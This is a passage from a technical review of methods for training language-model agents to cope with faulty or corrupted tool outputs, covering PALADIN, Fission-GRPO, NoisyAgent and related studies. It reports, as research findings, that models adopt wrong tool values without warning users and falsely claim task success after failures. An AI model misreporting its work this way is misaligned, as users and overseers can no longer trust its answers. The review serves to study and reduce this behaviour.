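For plausible errors, p lies between 1 and 100 and is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the values fall below 10. Without the sign reversal, about half of these errors therefore change the true value by less than 10%. For large errors, p runs from 101 to 10,000, which can turn 120 into anything from 241 to 12,120 when multiplying. Yang and colleagues draw again if the altered value rounds to the correct answer at three decimal places, because there would be no fault to detect. They also assign 75 problems to each of the four combinations of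 direction and sign, so that neither kind of change dominates the average.

Reversing the sign of a value reduced adoption more than making the error larger did. Among plausible errors, the 14 models adopted 56.3% of the values that kept their sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, a drop of almost 42 points. Average adoption fell by 11 points, from 35.5% for plausible errors to 24.5% for large ones. This makes sense because an agent can often work out the sign without doing the rest of the calculation. For example, a positive number raised to any power can't be negative.

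How often models adopted a wrong value also depended on the operation. When the sign was unchanged, they adopted 20.5% of the wrong values in addition and 64.4% in multiplication. The same rule can therefore produce faults of different difficulty in different problems.

These figures come from models without any fault training, but they suggest a risk in training only on conspicuous faults. If an agent learned to reject every value with a reversed sign but otherwise behaved as before, its adoption rate on an even mix of the two kinds of fault would fall from 35.5% to about 28%. The training would seem to have worked, even though the agent would still accept 144 in place of 120 as often as before. Conspicuous faults may also contribute little to reinforcement learning. If an agent already rejects −144 in every attempt, all its rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

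A training set should include plausible errors, which keep the sign, order of magnitude and format of the true value. The researcher should also record which of these properties each fault keeps and report results separately for each type, because an average over the whole set can hide a complete failure on the plausible errors.

### Whether the agent could have known

Making faults less conspicuous makes some of them impossible to detect. If a calculator returns 480 for 12 × 34, the agent can catch the error by multiplying the numbers itself. But if a currency service quotes 0.92 euros to the dollar when the true rate is 0.90, the agent can't know that the quote is wrong without a second source. It could notice a rate of 9.2, since it probably has a rough idea of the normal range.

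Other checks compare a new return with something the agent already has from the task. Kraishan's examples are a fuel reading higher than the tank's capacity, a list that has lost an item since the agent last saw it, and a stock symbol that doesn't belong to the company in the request.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. When a sub-agent's summary contained a false claim, models adopted it 24.0% of the time for well-known older papers, but 55.4% of the time for papers published after the models' training data ended. The sub-agent didn't include the source text, so for the newer papers the models had little to check the claim against. In search, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. Missing knowledge explains only part of this, because the override rate in search was above one half in every group.

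Suppose a researcher builds 1,000 episodes with the currency service and slightly alters the rate in 300 of them. The agent has no second source, and the altered rates look like ordinary ones. The researcher labels those 300 "should have detected" and the other 700 "should have accepted". Nothing the agent sees distinguishes the two groups, so it can't learn a rule for telling them apart.

With supervised fine-tuning, the best way to match these labels is to reject 30% of all quotes at random. The agent would reject about 90 of the 300 wrong rates and 210 of the 700 correct ones. Its detection rate and its false-distrust rate would both be 30%, so its sensitivity, d′, would be zero. If training instead gave one point for each correct decision, the best policy would be to accept everything, which earns 700 points. If more than half of the rates were wrong, it would be to reject everything.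 The agent gains nothing by learning to check in either case, because these quotes can't be checked. It learns only how suspicious to be, and it may carry that suspicion over to tools that it could check.

The target must therefore be the same for the altered and the correct quote until the agent has evidence that distinguishes them. If the agent has no other source, it should give the rate and name the service it came from, without claiming that the service is wrong. If a mistake would be costly, it should also say that it couldn't confirm the rate. If a second source exists and the amount justifies the effort, the agent should check it before answering. If the two disagree, the agent should report the disagreement or look for further evidence, since the conflict doesn't show which source is wrong.

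| What the tool returns | Evidence the agent can get | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 480 for 12 × 34 | Its own arithmetic | Answer $408 and mention the calculator's error |
| A list with an item missing | An earlier copy of the list | Request the list again, or say that it may be incomplete |
| A slightly wrong exchange rate, with another service available | The other service's rate | Compare the two and report any conflict |
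| A slightly wrong exchange rate, with no other service | None | Give the rate and its source, and say that it is unconfirmed |
| A correct exchange rate, with no other service | None | Exactly the same as in the previous case |

The second source must also be independent of the first. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, another search is unlikely to expose the fault, because it returns the same wrong answer. Their test is still useful for measuring reliance on a tool, but in training it would often punish an agent even though it had checked.

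Researchers can sort the episodes with the no-tool test used for the override rate. If the model passes the test, they can reasonably expect it to notice when the tool returns a wrong result. If the model fails, the episode needs a second source or the more modest target in the table.

The target should cover the final answer as well as the agent's reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which one reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Think, adopted a plausible wrong value from the code executor. It had written the correct value in its reasoning in 73.0% of these runs, yet it never warned the user. If the agent were rewarded just for noticing a problem, many of these runs would have counted as successes.

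### Leaving a way to succeed

Even a fault that the agent can detect may leave it unable to complete the task. For example, if the only order database is down, the agent cannot get the order total. An episode is solvable if there is still a correct way to reach the goal. In an unsolvable episode, an honest report of the problem has to count as success.

Kraishan lets later calls work normally, so the agent can still complete the task. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, the executor never recovers, but the models can usually calculate the answer without it. The search test is harder because the models can get the right answer only from memory, and they often couldn't recall it.

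Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 452 separate questions, presenting each once with correct search results and once with corrupted ones. In a quarter of the corrupted versions, four of the five results contained the correct answer and one contained a wrong answer, so a model could identify the correct answer by comparing them. In the other three quarters, most results did not contain the correct answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so a model received zero reward whether it honestly reported that it couldn't confirm the answer or repeated the false claim.

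Chen and colleagues state that their changes to the user's behaviour, such as vague or inconsistent requests, leave the task solvable. For tool faults, they make only the weaker promise that the interaction can continue. They also discard groups of rollouts in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so an unsolvable task usually only wastes computation. The problem is more serious when one attempt succeeds by luck, because GRPO gives that attempt a large positive advantage and makes all of its text more likely, including any unfounded claim that the tool was faulty.

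Before training, researchers can run a scripted solution through each faulty episode to check that it can be solved. For a momentary fault, the script would follow the reference solution and repeat the failed call. For a wrong exchange rate, it would query the second service. If no script limited to the agent's tools and knowledge can reach the goal, researchers should add a way to reach it or change the scoring.

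### Keeping the environment consistent

A fault can make a tool's output disagree with the environment's hidden state, such as the orders in a database, but the state itself should still make sense. Kraishan corrupts only the returned value and leaves the environment as it would be after a successful call. For example, a tool might report an order total of $480 while the database still contains $408, so a later lookup can expose the error.

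This is harder with tools that change something. Chen and colleagues describe their noise as a function that alters the original tool response. Suppose the original response confirmed a refund and the altered one is an error message. The refund has already gone through, so an agent that tries again might issue a second one. If the score depends on the final state of the database, the agent would lose points for retrying, which is normally good practice.

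Real timeouts are ambiguous in the same way, so researchers don't need to avoid such cases. They can either block the action whenever the tool reports a failure, or let it go through and give the agent a way to look up the result. In the second version, the agent should learn to check the refund's status before trying again.

To control for inconsistency, a researcher can run automatic checks on every task before collecting any data. Kraishan's checks confirm that fault-free runs contain no injected faults, that each fault fires exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that the same inputs always produce the same fault. They also confirm that silent corruption changes the returned value but leaves its type and the environment's state alone. (The type may change when the real result is empty, because a placeholder takes its place, but this happened in only 2 of 374 trials.)

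### Removing shortcuts

An agent in training will use any pattern that predicts the fault, including patterns unrelated to whether the tool's output is true. If a language model rewrites every corrupted search result while the correct ones keep their original wording, the agent can learn to recognise the rewriter's style. It would score well in training but accept a wrong answer from an ordinary website.

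The most direct control for style is to have the same model rewrite the same passages in the correct results without changing their meaning. Yang and colleagues did something close to this with their document summaries, though they didn't present it as such a control. The same model wrote the correct summary and both corrupted versions. Each corrupted summary had to contain five sentences, 90 to 160 words and a single edit. When the edit replaced a claim, at least 85% of the content words had to stay the same.

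A researcher can also train a simple classifier to tell faulty returns from correct ones using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and common phrases. The classifier doesn't have the question or any knowledge of the facts, so it should do no better than chance on new examples. If it does better, the agent could probably learn to spot faults from the same features.

Altering values by a rule also leaves traces. With p = 20, the formula changes the order total of $408 to $489.60 or $340. Twelve items at a whole-dollar price can't cost $489.60, so an agent can detect the fault from the cents. Rounding the altered value to the same precision as the original removes this clue.

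The code-executor rule also has a subtler weakness for training. It scales every number a program prints by the same factor, so if the factor is 1.2, a printed 1 becomes 1.2. An agent could learn to print 1 before each calculation and detect the distortion every time. It could also use the executor to check whether 12 × 34 equals 408, since the output, "True", contains no number to distort. Neither trick would detect an outdated price or a wrong search result. Yang and colleagues used the rule only for testing, but anyone who trains with it should include some faults that alter only the final value, and test the agent on faults that follow a different rule.

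Timing, tools and topics can become shortcuts in the same way. The agent can learn to distrust the second call if faults always occur there, or the calculator if no other tool fails. The remedy is to vary where faults occur and to include a fault-free version of every task, as Yang and colleagues did with their 452 training questions. The agent then sees the same question and tool with both correct and faulty returns, so neither the question nor the tool predicts whether the result is wrong.

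## Training agents to recover from explicit errors

Engineers know how a program should respond to most error messages. It should wait and retry after a timeout, fix its request after a format error, and stop after a refused login. A researcher can therefore write good responses to injected errors and train a model to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. The reported gains are large, but they come partly from help the agent receives while it runs.

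### How PALADIN builds its examples

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80% of which include a failure. The tasks come from ToolBench, a public collection built on more than 16,000 real web services.

A program injects an error at a chosen step of a trajectory, such as a database timeout when the agent looks up an order. It cuts the trajectory there because the original continuation no longer fits. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, receives the task, the tool descriptions, the error and the conversation so far, and writes a new continuation. In this continuation, the agent might repeat the call after a pause, change the arguments, switch to another tool, or explain to the user why it can't finish the task. Each corrective step begins with the label "Recovery:".

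The continuations matter as much as the failures. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on injected failures without the continuations, the agents tended to retry once and miss chances to switch tools or change the plan. The paper gives no figures for the drop.

The labels may be less reliable than the dataset's size suggests. In the paper's sample trajectory, a step is labeled "Recovery:" even though the tool return before it has an empty error field and contains the requested user profile. Vuddanti and colleagues also attribute their seven error classes to *TOOLSCAN*, but the classes only partly match Kokane and colleagues' list, and they mix the agent's mistakes (calling a tool that doesn't exist) with the tool's failures (returning incomplete output).

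The training loss gives additional weight to the corrective steps:

loss = ordinary imitation loss + λ × imitation loss on the text after "Recovery:" labels

With λ = 1, for example, each word of a recovery would count twice.

To adjust the models cheaply, Vuddanti and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

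output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

Here x is the input, r (the rank) is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, as in PALADIN, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. Freezing W limits how much the model can forget, as do the trajectories with no failure that make up the remaining 20% of the data.

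### The recovery dictionary

The teacher also had a dictionary of more than 55 failures, each paired with a recommended response. Vuddanti and colleagues compiled it from developer forums, software documentation, engineering blogs and earlier research. These are some of its recommendations:

| Error | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Invalid access key | Check the key, and if it is missing or invalid, stop and report the failure |
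| Too many requests | Wait as long as the service asks, then retry |
| Internal server error | Retry with growing delays, and report the failure after three or four attempts |
| Resource not found | Check the address, and if it is correct, try another tool |
| Malformed output | Retry, and if the problem recurs, use a more tolerant parser or another tool |

The trained agent also uses the dictionary. When a tool returns an error, the system compares it with the stored failures, retrieves the most similar one, and carries out the recommended response. PALADIN's main results therefore reflect the combined performance of the trained model and the dictionary lookup.

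Some of the longer entries contain advice that would be hard to carry out outside a simulation. One example is to synchronize the system clock and generate new credentials. Few agents that look up orders have a tool for synchronizing the clock, but in the simulation the scripted reply is that the clock is now synchronized.

### What the 89.86% figure means

The most quoted result is a rise in recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The 23.75% is for an untrained Gemma-3-12B on PaladinEval, a test that Vuddanti and colleagues built by adding failures to ToolBench tasks. The 89.86% is probably a misprint, since the results table has 89.68% and the abstract contains both figures. The abstract also calls the rise a relative improvement of 66%, but it is a rise of 66 percentage points, which nearly quadruples the rate.

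Other reported numbers also disagree. Gemma's task success is 78.38% in the table but 87.4% in the text, and the training details list a 27-billion-parameter Gemma instead of a 12-billion-parameter one. The *PALADIN* project page gives recovery as 86%. These discrepancies don't reverse the result, but they make the exact figures hard to trust.

The recovery rates on PaladinEval, in percent, were:

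| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | Trained on error–correction pairs | CRITIC | PALADIN without dictionary | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

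The full system had the highest recovery rate with every model, both on the first set of tasks and on a second set from another study, where its rates ranged from 73.3% to 92.9%. Training on successful trajectories alone helped three of the four models only a little, which supports the case for including failures in the training data.

The dictionary's share of the total gain ranged from about a third for AM-Thinking to just over half for Llama. Without it, Gemma's recovery fell from 89.7% to 61.4%, so training contributed about 38 points of the 66-point gain and the dictionary the other 28.

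Without the dictionary, every trained model also recovered less often than the CRITIC baseline. In CRITIC, a model reviews and revises its own actions, but Vuddanti and colleagues changed the method considerably. In their version, a second model checks each tool return and, when it finds an error, directs the agent to a list of prepared recovery actions. The agent had a 70% chance of being able to consult the list. With Gemma, this arrangement reached 76.3%, about 15 points more than the trained model on its own. Access to the list most of the time seems to have helped more than training on 50,000 examples, though one caption describes the runs without the dictionary as tests on unseen errors, so the comparison may not be exact. No experiment tests an untrained model with full use of the dictionary, which would show how much the training adds.

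The definition of recovery also favours PALADIN. The recovery rate is the share of encountered failures that the agent recovered from, and GPT-5 judges each recovery using guidelines that list the expected strategies. The PALADIN agents learned their strategies from GPT-5, so they may score well partly because their responses resemble the guidelines. GPT-5 also simulates the tools, whereas Kraishan checked recovery against the final state of a working environment. A run can apparently count as recovered even if the agent never completed the task, because the recommended response to an invalid key is to stop and report it.

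Stopping and admitting failure is still valuable, and PALADIN's agents did it more often. After a failure, the untrained Gemma falsely claimed success in 71% of cases, compared with about 17% for the full system. A modest drawback is that the average number of steps rose from about 2.1 to 3.2.

These results provide no evidence about silent faults. The simulator had an option for a "silent failure", but Vuddanti and colleagues don't break down their results by type of fault, so we can't tell whether any test contained a plausible wrong value or what the agents did with one. Every error in the paper's printed catalogue is visible, such as an error code, a timeout or data in the wrong format. The dictionary couldn't have helped with a calculator that returns 480 for 12 × 34, because there is no error to look up.

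### Which steps the model should imitate

A trajectory that contains a recovery also contains the error that preceded it, and a model trained to imitate the whole trajectory will learn both. To prevent this, researchers *mask* parts of the trajectory, keeping them in the model's input but excluding them from the loss.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the standard rule is to train only on text the model generated: its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Tool results and retrieved passages are masked from the training loss, because an agent should learn what to do after reading "request timed out" and doesn't need to learn to write that message.

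The standard rule doesn't remove the agent's own mistakes, because the agent chose that text too. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, mask those as well. Suppose that the agent types the letter x as a multiplication sign, and the calculator accepts only an asterisk:

| Part of the trajectory | Written by | In the model's input? | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
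| Call to the calculator with "12 x 34" | Agent | Yes | No, because it is a mistake |
| Error: unknown symbol "x" | Calculator | Yes | No, because a tool wrote it |
| Call to the calculator with "12 * 34" | Agent | Yes | Yes |
| 408 | Calculator | Yes | No, because a tool wrote it |
| Reply that the order costs $408 | Agent | Yes | Yes |

Each of the agent's steps has a weight w, which is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other:

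loss = sum over steps of [ w × sum over the step's tokens of −log p(token, given everything before it) ]

If the model gives a token in the corrected call a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, and training will push the probability up. The mistaken call is masked, so it adds nothing to the loss, whatever its probability. It stays in the context so that the model practises correcting the error in the situation where it occurs. Masking stops training from making the mistake more likely, but doesn't directly make it less likely.

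Slinko and colleagues tested the method on software repair. They took an agent's attempts to fix problems in existing code, 5,000 that passed the tests and 5,000 that failed, and paid $660 to have Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps in the failed ones. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and ran it seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

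| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| All 10,000 attempts, no masking of mistakes | 28.5% |
| The 5,000 successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 attempts, harmful steps in failed ones masked | 32.2% |

Adding the failed attempts made the model worse without masking and slightly better with it. The gain from adding masked failures rather than discarding them was 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), close to the 1.1 points by which two models differ on average when only the random training seed changes. A second comparison, which used only failed attempts and repeated the training several times, gave a similar gain, from 28.5% to 29.7%. The share of issues that a model resolved at least once in seven runs was 45.8% with or without the masked failures, so the failures seem to have made the model more consistent without helping it solve new problems.

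The weak point is the critic, Claude, which caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled set of 444. Of the steps it called harmful, 40% were not. Most harmful steps therefore stayed in the loss. When Slinko and colleagues also masked the harmful-looking steps in successful attempts, the result fell to 29.4%, perhaps because the critic removed useful steps along with bad ones.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A program searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the agent step that triggered each one, unless the agent was deliberately reproducing a bug or running tests. This raised performance by more than 2 points.

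Neither experiment involved broken tools, and the rule needs to change for injected faults. If the order database times out, the call before the timeout was correct, and the model should still learn from it. The mistakes to mask are the ones that come afterwards, such as repeating the call ten times without pausing or inventing an order total. A program that masks every step followed by an error message would exclude the good call and train on the invented total.

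### Learning from the agent's own errors

In PALADIN, the researchers choose the failures and a stronger model writes the recoveries. Training examples can also come from the agent's own mistakes. In *ToolReflection*, Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025) ran a model on tool-use tasks, collected the calls that failed, and turned each into a training example containing the incorrect call, the tool's error message and the correct call.

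Their clearest test used 89 questions that required one of five real tools, including a unit converter and a flight schedule. The training data didn't include these tools, and the prompt gave no examples of how to call them. Vicuna-13B had three attempts at each question. When trained without the correction examples, it answered 40.4% correctly on the first attempt and 40.4% after the third, so the error messages didn't improve its accuracy. When trained with them, it answered 44.9% correctly on the first attempt and 62.9% after the third.

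Polyakov and colleagues report results for both attempts, so readers can separate recovery from general skill. The final score rose from 36 questions to 56, and only four of those 20 came from better first attempts. The sample is small and the model dates from 2023, but a gain this large is unlikely to be chance. The abstract's larger figure of 56.2 points compares the trained model with one that also lacked other new training data.

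When Polyakov and colleagues added the corrections in a separate stage after the main training, the final score still rose to 57.3%, but first-attempt accuracy fell from 40.4% to 33.6%. The model got better at fixing errors but also made more of them. Training on ordinary examples and corrections together avoided the drop in first-attempt accuracy.

The benefit was smaller in other tests. When the prompt included an example of each tool's use, the mixed training left the score unchanged at 72.9%. On ToolBench, the share of completed tasks rose from 42.6% to 44.3%, and on 100 tasks that required several dependent calls, the model solved 17 instead of 13. Error messages seem to help most when the documentation is poor, since the model then has no other way to learn what the tool accepts.

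Some later methods add a written diagnosis between the error and the correction. In *ReGRPO* (2026), a teacher model uses the failed action and its result to write a structured explanation of the failure. The agent learns to produce this explanation before it tries again.

### Fission-GRPO

In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect errors continuously while the model trains, whereas Polyakov and colleagues collected theirs once. Their method adds two stages to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task.

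In the first stage, the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from their rewards as usual. In the second stage, each attempt with an invalid format or a low correctness score receives an error message. Format errors receive a fixed message. For other mistakes, a separate model writes the message based on both the failed call and the correct one. Zhang and colleagues built this *error simulator* by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on about 2,000 examples.

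The third stage combines the original task, the failed call and the message into a new task. The current model makes several fresh attempts at it, and GRPO compares them. The method is named for the way one failure splits into many attempts at recovery. It uses the newest failures first, so that they resemble the mistakes the model would make now.

The new attempts help with tasks where every first attempt fails, because ordinary GRPO learns nothing from those tasks. Suppose the error message enables three of eight new attempts to succeed and earn a reward of 1. Each success then has an advantage of √((5/8)/(3/8)), or about 1.29, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.77, so the model can learn from the task.

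Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL v4, a newer version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that Kraishan used. The environment returns error messages and allows up to 20 retries.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, simulated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80% | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
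| Qwen3-4B | 19.37% | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75% | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

The paper's headline gain for the 8B model, from 42.75% to 46.75%, is measured from a model already trained with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO added the first 14 points, and the new stages added 4. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 44.88% without any recovery stage, so the advantage over the best alternative is about 2 points.

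Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of tasks completed among those in which at least one error occurred. For the 8B model, this rate rose by 5.7 points on average, while success without any error rose by 1.75 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from recovery, and the model's ordinary skill did not decline. In one task, the GRPO model lost track of a file it had moved and invented a parameter for the command that lists files, while the Fission-GRPO model searched for the file and continued.

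The benchmark has 800 multi-turn tasks, so 4 points is 32 tasks. With two independent samples of that size, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the result for one model would be inconclusive on its own. But both versions faced the same tasks, and all three model sizes improved by 3.3 to 4.5 points, which makes a real but modest effect more likely.

### Fresh errors and fixed collections

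Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of errors becomes less useful as the agent learns. An agent that has stopped typing "12 x 34" gains nothing from more examples of correcting it, and may now fail at later steps that it never used to reach. Recoveries may also suit the model better when it writes them itself, because a teacher's recovery can depend on abilities that a small model lacks, whereas a successful resampled attempt is one the model has already made.

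The evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept training length the same but limited how often the recovery stage could run. Accuracy was stable when the stage ran often but fell when it ran rarely. However, running it rarely also produces fewer recovery examples, so the decline might have nothing to do with their age. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would compare fresh errors with an equally large set collected before training.

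The argument is also weaker for tool faults than for mistakes by the agent. The errors in Fission-GRPO are faulty calls to working tools, and these change as the model improves. A timeout stays the same and only the agent's response to it changes, so a researcher could keep a fixed set of injected faults and resample the responses. A fixed set can also include rare events, such as an expired licence, that an agent might otherwise never encounter during training.

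### What the agent learns from an error message

One experiment replaced the simulated messages with a single generic one, which said only that the call had failed and that the model should check the format, function name and parameters. Training with this message kept 19% to 31% of the improvement over GRPO. The rest depended on specific messages from a simulator that had access to the correct call. One example in the paper states the value a parameter requires, which is more help than many real tools give.

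Polyakov and colleagues found a similar limit on which errors their model could fix. It corrected 57% of parameter format errors, where the error message usually identifies the problem. It did much worse when a parameter had a valid format but the wrong value.

The methods also take their training faults from the errors that tools report. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns. It sorted the 24,510 error returns into eight families and injected examples of each into training environments. These faults are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only failures that a tool reported. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains agents to diagnose and repair failed calls, lists noisy tool outputs and partial outages among the problems its tests don't cover.

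All this training teaches an agent to read an error message and choose a sensible next step, a skill it can use only when there is a message. In one of Polyakov and colleagues' examples, a user wanted the coordinates of the Rue de l'Église in Paris. The model gave the mapping tool only the street name, and the tool returned the coordinates of a Rue de l'Église in Boësses, a different town. The result was well formed and included no error message for the model to act on.

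## Reinforcement learning in a faulty environment

With reinforcement learning, the researcher can reward the agent for completing tasks while some of its tools fail or return wrong values. If the agent gets more reward when it checks that a street is in Paris before passing on the coordinates, it can learn to check, even without an error message or a written example of recovery.

But faults also make the rewards harder to learn from. A rollout may fail because the agent handled a fault badly, or only because it contained a fault that the other rollouts did not. If faults are too common, every rollout may fail, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. NoisyAgent, the training method from Chen and colleagues, addresses these problems by keeping some rollouts clean, scoring clean and noisy rollouts separately, and adding noise gradually.

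### How NoisyAgent adds noise

The training tasks are conversations in which a language model plays a customer. Besides tool noise, Chen and colleagues add *user noise*, such as vague or inconsistent requests and irrelevant detail. Training then follows a loop:

1. The agent attempts each task many times in parallel. At the start of training, every attempt is clean.
2. Later, a share of the attempts contains noise and the rest stay clean.
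3. For each kind of noise, the method compares success on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks.
4. If the gap is below 0.05, the method raises that kind of noise. More attempts receive it, and it also becomes harder: tools misbehave more often, or the customer behaves worse.
5. Noisy attempts never exceed half of the total.

The gap is a simple difference:

gap = success rate of clean rollouts − success rate of noisy rollouts

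The method keeps the agent practising with noise that it can nearly handle. Suppose the agent completes 60% of its clean rollouts and 48% of its noisy ones. The gap is 12 percentage points, so the method leaves the noise unchanged. After more training, the rates are 64% and 61%. The gap is now only 3 points, so the method raises the noise, which will probably widen the gap again.

A threshold of 0.05 requires measuring the gap fairly precisely. The main text describes 32 tasks per training step with 64 rollouts each. If half of those 2,048 rollouts are noisy, the standard error of the gap is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The appendix instead gives 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each, for which the standard error could reach 4.4 points, nearly as large as the threshold. With so few rollouts, the method would sometimes raise the noise by chance unless it averaged the gap over several steps.

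### Scoring clean and noisy rollouts separately

GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so mixing clean and noisy rollouts in one group makes the comparison unfair. Suppose the agent attempts the order task eight times, four with working tools and four with noise, and succeeds in three of the clean rollouts and one of the noisy ones.

If all eight form a single group, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. Chen and colleagues instead compute the mean and standard deviation within each set of four:

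| Rollouts | Rewards | Pooled: success / failure | Separate: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1 / −1 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| Noisy | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 / −1 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

With pooling, the four noisy advantages add up to −2. If the agent retried after a timeout in all four noisy rollouts, the update would make retrying less likely, even though retrying may have been the right response and the noise may have caused the failures. With separate groups, the four advantages add up to zero, so a step that all four share gets no net push. The update acts mainly on the differences between the one noisy success and the three failures.

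Pooling makes each update less reliable, and agent training is already unstable. But it doesn't necessarily bias what the agent learns in the long run. The agent doesn't affect which rollouts receive noise, so the resulting errors should largely cancel over many updates.

Separate groups also change how much the agent learns from each outcome. A noisy success now has three times the advantage of a clean one, because it is rarer within its group. For the same reason, a clean failure counts three times as much as a noisy one.

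The difference is largest when every noisy rollout fails. If all four failed and the clean results stayed the same, pooling would give each noisy rollout an advantage of −0.77. Training would then discourage everything the agent did under noise, including an honest statement that it couldn't get the total. With separate groups, all four noisy advantages would be zero, so the noisy rollouts wouldn't affect training. For the agent to learn from noisy rollouts, the noise has to stay mild enough for some of them to succeed, which is a good reason to raise it gradually.

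This reasoning is sound, but Chen and colleagues don't compare separate groups with pooled ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their training settings also list the same normalization for NoisyAgent and the baseline without noise, so it is unclear exactly how they implemented the separation.

### Results on noisy and clean tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their main baseline is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole response changes, instead of the probability of each token. NoisyAgent is GSPO with noise added, so comparing the two gives the best estimate of the noise's effect.

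They tested the models on *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds user and tool noise to two existing benchmarks. τ²-Bench has customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. To produce the noise, Wang and colleagues gave a language model instructions that they had tuned to lower the score of a strong agent as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Each score below is the average percentage of tasks completed over the six domains, with equal weight for each domain:

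| Model | Test | Untrained | GSPO, no noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Noisy | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 19.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Noisy | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 28.7 | 35.9 | 37.7 |

Training with noise raised scores on noisy tasks by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one, compared with training without noise. More than half of the total improvement on noisy tasks came from training on clean tasks, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness is general skill at the task.

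The clean scores also rose slightly, by 1.3 and 1.8 points. On the Delivery tasks, the 8B model's clean gain of one point amounts to four more successes in 400 attempts. NoisyAgent beat every baseline in all six domains with both models, so the noise doesn't seem to have damaged clean performance. It is less certain that the noise improved it, because the comparisons share the same few trained models. Chen and colleagues repeated each test four times but report only one training run per method. A run took three to five days on 32 or 64 high-end GPUs, so repeating it would have been expensive.

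The noisy scores measure performance on noise much like that used in training. The benchmark's tool noise consists of failures, incomplete responses, erroneous outputs, misleading signals and redundant information, which closely matches NoisyAgent's list. Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also worked on NoisyAgent. This overlap isn't improper, but the scores are weak evidence of how agents handle faults that the designers hadn't thought of. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' ToolRL-DR leaves tool failures out of training and tests on them afterwards.

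The training and test tasks may overlap too. The main text describes synthetic training environments, but according to the appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks used for both the clean and the noisy tests. If the appendix is right, the agents may have trained on the test tasks. The baselines would have had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods would still be informative, but all the trained models would probably do worse on new tasks.

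What the agents learned is also uncertain, because the scores measure task completion, not whether the agent noticed a fault. Chen and colleagues looked at 23 shop tasks in which NoisyAgent succeeded under noise and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, but the untrained model confirmed the items and then began recommending desk lamps. NoisyAgent processed both returns. This is an improvement in staying on task, and it may not be due to the noise, since the comparison is with an untrained model and GSPO alone might have fixed the same problem.

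The number of tool calls also doesn't suggest extra checking. On noisy shop tasks, the 8B agent made 11.4 calls per episode after NoisyAgent training and 13.7 after GSPO. An agent that had learned to compare suspicious returns with a second source would normally make more calls. The NoisyAgent-trained agent might have replaced several useless retries with a few good checks, but the paper doesn't break the calls down. The agent's messages became about twice as long, with or without noise.

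### Noise in half of the rollouts or in all of them

To find out which parts of the method matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the 8B model on the Delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Constant noise difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
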